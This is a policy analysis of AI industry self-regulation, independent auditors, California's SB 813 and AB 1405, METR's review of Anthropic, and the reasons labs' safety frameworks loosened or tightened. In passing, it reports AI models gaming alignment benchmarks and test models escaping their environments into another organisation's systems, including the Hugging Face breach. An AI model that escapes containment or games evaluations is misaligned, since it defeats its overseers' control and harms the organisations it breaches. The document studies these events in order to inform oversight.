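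No study has isolated the effect of making the standards compulsory. The country has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but such blackouts were rare before the law changed, so two decades without one is weak evidence that the change helped. The documents are better evidence of how the system works, and they show a regulator repeatedly finding vague wording in industry drafts and making the industry change it.

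This arrangement is the closest of the five to a law that would make an AI standards body's rules binding once a federal agency approved them. FERC can refuse a standard on its merits, which helps protect the system from the legal challenges that the horseracing law faced. But power companies have a stronger reason than AI companies to want strict rules for each other, because a neighbour's mistake can shut down their own equipment. Many can also pass compliance costs on to their customers with a regulator's permission, which AI companies cannot count on doing. An AI standard that took years to draft might also describe models that nobody used any more.

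### The five industries compared

| Arrangement | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | Who could punish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Trade association | Each company | The association, by expulsion, which it had not used by 2000 | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members, but probably had fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Trade association | Outside certifiers | The association | Certification had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents |
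| Nuclear power | The NRC set legal requirements; INPO set higher standards | Both | The NRC by law; INPO through peer pressure and insurance | Large improvement, but nobody can say how much INPO caused |
| 737 MAX | The FAA | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | The FAA | The FAA did not understand a dangerous system, and 346 people died |
| German banks | Regulators set the formula; banks built the models | Supervisors approved the models | Supervisors | Banks underreported risk, especially where they gained most |
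| Electricity, before the 2005 law | Industry council | The council and its regional groups | Nobody, for breaking the council's standards | Violations contributed to the 2003 blackout |
| Electricity, since 2007 | NERC, with FERC's approval | NERC, its regional bodies and FERC | NERC and FERC | Binding rules and real fines, but a long delay on cold weather |

The nuclear and electricity cases suggest that private rules work better when a public regulator can punish a company. Legal power was not enough for the FAA and the German supervisors, who had plenty of it but lacked an independent view of the facts. Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, and the banks knew more about their borrowers than the supervisors did. INPO did have an independent view, because its inspectors came from other plants and spent weeks on site.

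Five cases cannot establish how often self-regulation succeeds. These are well known largely because something went badly wrong, and an industry that kept itself safe would be less likely to attract an official inquiry. Failures that drew little attention are also missing. Choosing different cases could also change the impression. For example, the oil spill commission describes how US regulators stepped back from regulating coal ash and electric utilities relied on a voluntary plan. In 2008, a dam holding the ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. Adding that case would make self-regulation look worse, but it still wouldn't show how often self-regulation succeeds. The industries also differed in many ways, including the number of companies, the amount of competition and how easily outsiders could measure harm, so the table cannot show which difference mattered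 most.

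## Can independent auditors make up for weak government oversight?

Independent auditors can give a government an account of the facts from someone other than the company, which the FAA lacked at Boeing, but they cannot make a weak rule stricter. If the government has set no minimum standard, auditors usually measure a company against its own framework. An auditor's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who decides what it may see and publish.

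### What an auditor can check

The auditor's verdict depends on what the auditor is asked. Suppose Companies A and B have both released their models, which each scored 15 points, although A's framework set a limit of 10 and B's required only that executives consider the result.

| Question | What the auditor needs | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Internal records | No | Yes, if executives considered the result |
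| Is the framework adequate? | A standard that someone else has set | Only if the standard allows a limit as high as 10 points | Probably not, because it has no limit |
| Is the model safe to release? | The model, good tests and a limit on acceptable risk | Unclear until someone decides how much help is too much | The same |

An audit that checks only compliance would fault only Company A, which could pass the next audit by deleting its limit. Illinois's annual audit has this weakness, as did the outside certification of Responsible Care.

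Whether a model is safe is the hardest question to audit because the science is immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says companies' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may have learned to game it. She therefore wants outsiders to investigate and publish new evidence before anyone tries to certify that a company is safe.

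Her argument is weaker for dangers that are easier to test, such as a model's help with the laboratory task.

### California's two laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires California to designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
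|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The state's Government Operations Agency | The same agency |
| What an auditor needs | Designation, if it wants the official title | Registration, to sell or carry out a covered audit |
| Must AI companies hire an auditor? | No | No; the rules apply to auditors |
| Main deadline | Criteria for designation by 1 January 2028 | Register open by 1 January 2029, when unregistered audits become illegal |

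Under SB 813, an auditor applying for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the auditor is qualified, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill doesn't set a safety standard itself. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can also draw on existing standards, including those written by AI developers, so the criteria could come to include a standard from the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

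The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Companies may pay a verifier market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending or removing verifiers that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent their findings or show poor judgement.

SB 813 requires each verifier to send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The report does not have to include results for individual companies. The state could therefore know much about how a verifier works without learning that one of its clients had failed.

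Audits give companies a small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so a jury can hear that the company passed and still find against it.

Earlier versions of SB 813 went further. An early one would have let private bodies certify AI systems and might have given the developers of certified models some protection from liability, according to LegiPlex's summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. A later draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, kept the commission and defined audits to include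 assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

The final law has no commission. It defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, state law mostly means SB 53, which requires the company to follow its own framework. The Legislature thus removed much of what might have let auditors judge whether a framework was good enough. It also removed the strongest reason for a company to hire a lenient verifier, since a favorable verdict no longer protects the company from lawsuits.

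AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest became weaker. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version only bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company during the audit, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It also forbids audits by anyone with an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which might still exclude someone who had recently left the company. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General.

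These laws will be more useful if California adopts its officials' November recommendations, because it would already have a system for approving the verifiers.

### Regulatory markets

SB 813 resembles part of an older proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the job to the industry gives companies too much power. They would create a market between the two:

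1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every AI company covered by the system must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to develop better and cheaper methods, while the government checks their results.

For the laboratory task, the government might prohibit the release of any model that raises novices' success by more than 10 points. One private regulator might run trials with volunteers, and another might develop an automated test that predicts the trials' result in a day. Company B could choose either regulator, but it could no longer release its model, which raises success by 15 points, unless the regulator measured the increase incorrectly.

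California has adopted the licensing part of this idea but not the other two essential parts. SB 813 does not set an outcome or require companies to use a verifier.

One objection is that companies will choose the mildest regulator, because developers want quick approval. A private regulator that delays too many releases will lose customers to one that delays fewer. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government can withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the required outcome. A regulator that expected to lose its whole business for being lenient would have a reason to be strict.

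Their reply is convincing when bad outcomes are frequent and visible. If one private regulator's self-driving cars crashed twice as often as another's, the government would soon notice. But a lenient regulator of catastrophic AI risk could have a perfect record for years. The government could partly solve this by giving every licensed regulator the same model with a known dangerous ability and checking which regulators found it.

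A small market also makes the threat of withdrawal less believable. With only about five frontier developers, losing one client might cost a regulator a fifth of its income, and the government may have too few qualified regulators to shut one down. Accounting has this problem. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its client Enron, leaving only four large firms, and governments have had to consider what would happen if another failed.

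### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when companies choose and pay the people who grade them. An agency estimates how likely a bond is to default and grades it, with triple-A as the safest grade. Investors generally paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks selling the bonds.

Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to test whether payment by issuers affected the ratings. Between those dates, Moody's rated the same corporate bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once both charged issuers, the difference disappeared because Standard & Poor's had raised its ratings. It raised them only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower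 credit quality, where it had the most to gain from being generous.

The conflict grew much worse when banks started packaging home loans into complex securities. A few large banks brought the agencies most of this business and could ask several agencies for a provisional grade before choosing one. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report (2011), Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

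The fall in house prices surprised many people who had no stake in the ratings, so the downgrades don't prove that fees corrupted the agencies. The study of the 1970s is better evidence that they did. Together, the downgrades and the study suggest that a modest bias in ordinary times can become very harmful when the business grows and the products are hard to understand.

The rating agencies also had something like the licence that Hadfield and Clark propose. The SEC recognised certain agencies, and financial rules relied on their grades, for instance to limit what money-market funds could buy. But the government set no outcome that the ratings had to achieve, and a 2006 law barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods. Ratings were therefore valuable to issuers partly because the law required them, and nobody in government was responsible for checking their accuracy.

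In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign a credit rating agency to each complex security, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put such a system in place.

### The Gujarat experiment

A similar reform has worked in India. The state of Gujarat required polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit, but each factory hired and paid its own state-certified auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

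They studied 473 factories over two years and randomly chose 233 for the new system. It made several changes at once:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- **Re-checks:** independent engineers repeated a random sample of about 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the original visit.
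- **Bonuses:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing them rather than making random mistakes.

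Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the incentives mattered, not just the auditors' character. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

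This is the strongest evidence in favour of independent audits because the researchers assigned factories at random, which King and Lenox could not do in their study of the chemical industry. It cannot show which change mattered most, because the factories got all of them together. But re-checking is effective even when the sample is small. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, there is about an 89% chance that an auditor who falsifies ten readings will have at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

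Under SB 813, companies will choose their verifiers and pay them directly, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The bill's ban on making payment depend on the result is useful, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to favor the client. California could instead collect a fee from each frontier developer, assign the verifiers itself, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

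Such a system might be harder to run for AI. Gujarat had many auditors to choose from, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those already work with the developers. Repeating a test would be easier, though, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model, while auditors cannot go back and measure a factory's past emissions.

Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could close a factory. Honest audits helped because they showed the regulator which factories were breaking those limits. If each factory had been free to set its own limit, honest audits would have had much less effect.

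### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination of a frontier developer so far had no government backing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had "employee-like access" to the company. On 5 November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on computing power, staffing, the stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

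METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

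According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that one model had been an unusual jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. Access to the scores of unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

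METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met. METR's work may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic had already said it might soon meet the threshold.

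The main weakness was that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It used this right to remove "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could not describe:

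- key intermediate measures behind its conclusions
- its estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving
- details of what might slow the research down, and forecasts for future models

These gaps matter because Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling, and METR's confidence interval extends both above and below that. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published numbers whether the company had reached the threshold.

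METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. These terms were better than those for a shorter review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but METR had seen only the company's internal report and so had less confidential information to reveal.

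METR took no fee, so Anthropic could not influence it by threatening to stop paying. But Anthropic chose METR and could end its access, which can have a similar effect. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In Gujarat's reformed system, by contrast, a factory could not dismiss an auditor it disliked.

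A member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who didn't have the conflict to review that person's work. AB 1405 would have forbidden the discussions if they took place during the assessment and the assessment had been a covered audit by a registered auditor.

Cotra argues that publishing evidence is the best protection against friendly auditors, because other scientists can then judge the auditors' work. She thinks METR published enough from its August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models for a careful reader to interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Research methods are harder to publish than the history of an incident, because rivals could copy the methods.

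Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that disclosure could accelerate other developers' work. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The risk of accelerating other developers' work is a good reason to keep some evidence from competitors, but a much weaker reason to keep it from governments. A law could settle such disputes in advance by requiring auditors to give the regulator an unredacted report, with penalties for officials who leaked it.

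## When do private safety standards tighten, and when do they loosen?

An auditor can check whether a company meets its own safety standard, but the company still decides how strict that standard is. Companies tend to tighten voluntary standards when a law looks likely, and to loosen them when a law looks less likely or they fear falling behind rivals. Most of the evidence comes from pollution control. AI frameworks have followed this pattern fairly well so far, but there are too few AI companies, and their history is too short, to show which pressure matters most.

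### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why an industry that dislikes regulation might still restrain itself. Their model works in stages:

1. The companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Organising a campaign costs them time and money.
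3. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard. If they don't, the voluntary standard stands.

The companies can predict whether consumers will campaign for a law. Consumers will campaign only if the improvement they expect from the law is worth more than the campaign costs, and every voluntary cut in pollution makes that improvement smaller. The industry therefore cuts pollution just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile, provided the cuts cost less than facing the campaign.

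A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work in AI. Suppose companies, left alone, would release models that raise novices' success at the dangerous laboratory task by up to 30 percentage points, and a law would limit the increase to 10 points. Each point of reduction is worth $1 million to campaigners and costs the companies $3 million. A campaign costs $8 million and has an 80% chance of producing the law.

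If the companies do nothing, the campaign has an expected benefit of $16 million (0.8 × 20 points × $1 million), so the campaigners go ahead. If the companies adopt a voluntary limit of 20 points, a law would improve on it by only 10 points. The expected benefit falls to $8 million, which only covers the campaign's cost, and the campaigners give up. With the cost in millions of dollars, the loosest limit that prevents a campaign is:

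*voluntary limit = 10 + (cost of campaign ÷ chance of success)*

| Threat of law | Cost of campaign | Chance of success | Limit that prevents a campaign | Cost of that limit to companies | Expected cost to companies of a campaign | What companies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $8 million | 80% | 20 points | $30 million | $48 million | Adopt the 20-point limit |
| Weaker | $8 million | 50% | 26 points | $12 million | $30 million | Adopt the 26-point limit |
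| Very weak | $8 million | 40% | 30 points | Nothing | No campaign takes place | Nothing |
| Very strong | $2 million | 80% | 12.5 points | $52.5 million | $48 million | Nothing, and face the campaign |

When the chance that the campaign for a law succeeds drops from 80% to 50%, the companies loosen their limit from 20 points to 26, even though the models are just as dangerous. The companies also stop acting voluntarily when the threat of a law is very strong, because satisfying the campaigners would cost more than risking the law.

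Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, voluntary action leaves both industry and campaigners better off once savings on lobbying are counted. In the example, a strong threat gets campaigners a 10-point improvement, worth $10 million to them, without a campaign. A campaign would have gained them $8 million after costs. However, campaigners may value safety less than the public as a whole does. If each point were worth $5 million to the public, the public would have gained far more from the campaign.

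The model also assumes that companies can't easily reverse voluntary action. This is reasonable for a factory that has installed a filter, but an AI company can rewrite its framework after campaigners have disbanded, and the campaigners would then have to organise again.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to reduce their releases. This supports the theory, but places with many conservationists may also have more customers who dislike pollution and more neighbours willing to protest. The membership figures cannot fully separate those pressures from the threat of regulation.

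Experiments provide better evidence that voluntary action can reduce demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes tests of how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, so a single company that refuses can weaken the others' protection from stricter regulation.

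### Whether companies keep their promises

The threat of a law may persuade a company to make a promise but not to keep it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. The study examined whether these facilities' compliance practices and results then improved.

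Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Watching competitors may help because managers are more willing to spend on compliance when rivals can't save money by cheating. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, which is a serious weakness because those commitments would do the most good.

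Facilities were also more likely to follow through on a commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that promises something only to escape punishment may do just enough to look cooperative. But these facilities chose whether to commit, and the ones that did so unprompted may already have been better run.

Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement that deters companies from breaking the law. This is discouraging for AI policy, because no US agency routinely inspects frontier developers and the EU's AI Office has few staff.

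### Other pressures on a voluntary standard

When the public can't tell companies apart, an accident at one drives customers away from the others and makes rules for all of them more likely. This gives careful companies a reason to press careless ones to improve, as American nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. But a careless company can also benefit from the good name of the rest, as some members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme probably did. A shared reputation therefore does the most to raise safety standards when the companies can identify the worst performer and punish it.

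A company loses fewer customers by adopting a safeguard that delays a release if its rivals adopt it too. Companies therefore tend to tighten or loosen their standards together. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. However, governments were also asking for safety promises, at the White House in July 2023 and at Bletchley in November, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause.

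Companies agree on standards more easily when they are few and similar. In an industry of five, each company can watch the other four and suffers a large share of any damage to the industry's reputation. When there are a thousand companies, one company's effort makes little difference, and nobody notices if it stops trying. Similar companies also find a given rule about equally hard to follow. For example, monitoring how customers use a model is manageable for a developer that runs the model on its own servers, but nearly impossible for one that has published the weights.

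Liability can tighten standards because courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with normal practice in its industry. Once most developers have adopted a safeguard, developers without it become easier to sue. A court can also find that the whole industry has been careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them. Liability is weaker against catastrophes because a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has less reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Liability can also lead companies to make vaguer written promises, because a victim's lawyers can quote those promises in court.

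Large customers can make a standard a condition of doing business. Around 2000, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. But customers mostly insist on protection against losses they would suffer themselves. A bank that buys an AI coding tool will want strong protection for its data, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

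All of these pressures depend on someone noticing that a company has broken a promise. This is easier when the promise contains a number, such as xAI's limit on how often a model may lie. Companies may therefore improve what outsiders can see, such as published reports, while neglecting internal security.

### Why AI companies loosened their frameworks

In early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

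The companies mostly blamed competition. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation, according to Semafor. But Anthropic loosened its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, and it acknowledges in its policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and others carry on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

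New evidence about testing is another possible explanation. Anthropic had assumed it would be fairly clear when a model crossed a threshold, but its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and passing did not prove they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

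This is a good reason to stop relying on fixed thresholds, but a weaker reason to drop the pause. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the stronger safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. Cost probably explains more of the decision. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had managed to introduce at a reasonable cost, and gave up promises that it expected to be much harder to meet alone. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

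The politics of regulation had also changed. Google DeepMind and OpenAI introduced their new conditions within three months of President Trump's return to office, and Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons in 2026. This timing is consistent with Maxwell and colleagues' model, which predicts that voluntary standards will fall when the threat of regulation weakens.

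Anthropic's explanation differs from the model's, in which companies restrain themselves to avoid a law. Anthropic says it had hoped its thresholds would help persuade governments to bind every developer, and that when governments did not, it could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. Under either explanation, promises would weaken as a law became less likely, so the timing is not evidence for one over the other. California's SB 53 had also taken effect the month before Anthropic dropped its commitment, so the threat of law was not falling everywhere.

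Anthropic has also since filed to go public, and investors might dislike a promise that could halt its main business. This may have been a motive for the change, but there is no direct evidence for it. Mowshowitz thought that blaming the change on competitive pressure was too simple but did not seem wrong. That is a fair reading, since competition made every other problem harder to solve.

### Why OpenAI asked for stricter laws

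OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, it asked California to make the law stricter, becoming the first major AI lab to request any change to it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | OpenAI proposes compulsory federal testing, and asks Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks |
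| July | OpenAI discloses that models it was testing got out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems; Anthropic and Meta disclose similar incidents days later |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| 18 August | OpenAI says that an upcoming model, Astra, may have reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity |
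| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules and endorses four California bills |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to watch for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security, and maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin notes that the July incidents had not triggered California's disclosure rules, so the request addressed a gap in the law.

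OpenAI also tightened its own practices. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as separate signs of growing risk. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security, and began rewriting its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

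In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, criticised the "fragmented system of private governance" in which labs largely set their own rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed California's two bills on AI auditors, a bill to protect young people who use chatbots, and a bill on screening orders for synthetic genes. He wrote that OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills but reconsidered after "the recent jump in capabilities". He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it.

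OpenAI's endorsements are weak evidence that it changed its mind. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could not have changed their text, and Governor Newsom signed the two bills on auditors the same day. The request to amend SB 53 is better evidence because the amendment would have created new legal duties for OpenAI itself.

New capabilities and the July incidents are the most direct explanation for that request. OpenAI made it within weeks of both, and asked for rules on the stage of development at which the incidents had happened. But they can't explain everything, because OpenAI had already proposed compulsory federal testing in June, and Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had called for stronger rules before OpenAI disclosed its incident. The clearest change after July was that OpenAI, which had wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety,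 now asked a state to go further.

Meta disclosed a similar incident, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the White House's draft order on a standards body. So an incident alone isn't enough to make a company support stricter rules. Meta's history of releasing open-weight models may be part of the reason, since many safeguards that suit OpenAI would be more burdensome for Meta or wouldn't work at all.

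OpenAI may also have wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that Darren Kimura, a chief executive, thinks OpenAI could absorb the cost of the new safeguards more easily than some competitors. If a law required monitoring like OpenAI's, OpenAI would pay little more than it already did, while a rival without it might need about a fifth more computing power. Lehane wanted to exempt start-ups and small developers, so the extra cost would fall mainly on other large labs. That could be unfair to them, but it would also remove the competitive disadvantage OpenAI faces when it is careful and they are not.

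The election results came too late to influence OpenAI in August or September. The company might have expected opponents of regulation to do badly, and Lehane's talk of an open "policy window" suggests that he thought new laws were coming. But he didn't mention the elections, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a super PAC that had campaigned against a sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

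Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that the request could also help OpenAI show investors and regulators that it favoured safe development. That would matter more to a company preparing to go public, but neither Lehane's post nor the timing of the request shows that a listing was the reason for it.

Regulators had also become more threatening. The EU could now fine OpenAI, and in August a group of state attorneys general warned the company that they intended to act over the July incident. In the simplest version of Maxwell and colleagues' model, a company under threat improves its own standard to avoid a law. That fits OpenAI's new monitoring but not its request for stricter legislation. The request makes more sense if OpenAI thought it could no longer prevent new rules, as in the last row of the invented example, because a company in that position gains more from shaping a law than from fighting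 it.

OpenAI also promised to help other labs write voluntary standards "with or without government support". Lehane said these should add to compulsory rules rather than replace them. The experiments with environmental programmes suggest voluntary standards could still reduce demand for a law, even if the companies don't intend that. The effect might be smaller if Meta and other developers didn't take part.

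### Which explanations the AI evidence supports

| Condition | Evidence from AI | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' conduct | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made some safeguards depend on what competitors do | The best supported, though it relies heavily on the companies' own explanations |
| Threat of law | Promises weakened as federal regulation became less likely, and OpenAI tightened its practices after EU enforcement began | Plausible, but competition and the models' abilities were changing too |
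| Shared reputation | Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents within days of OpenAI | Weak, because OpenAI's disclosure may simply have prompted them to look for similar problems |
| Number and likeness of companies | Three leading labs began planning joint standards, while Meta and Cohere objected to similar plans | Some support, from very few companies |
| Ease of spotting a breach | Critics could challenge xAI because its framework contained a number | Shows that a precise promise helps critics, not that it makes companies stricter |
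| Liability and customer demands | No clear case of either changing a framework | Untested |

The effects of competition and the threat of law are especially hard to separate. Researchers would need to compare companies that face similar competition but different laws, and nearly all the leading developers sell in both California and the EU. SB 53 exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its duty to publish a framework. But those companies usually have weaker models and less money for safety, so a difference between their frameworks and the leading developers' might have nothing to do with the law.
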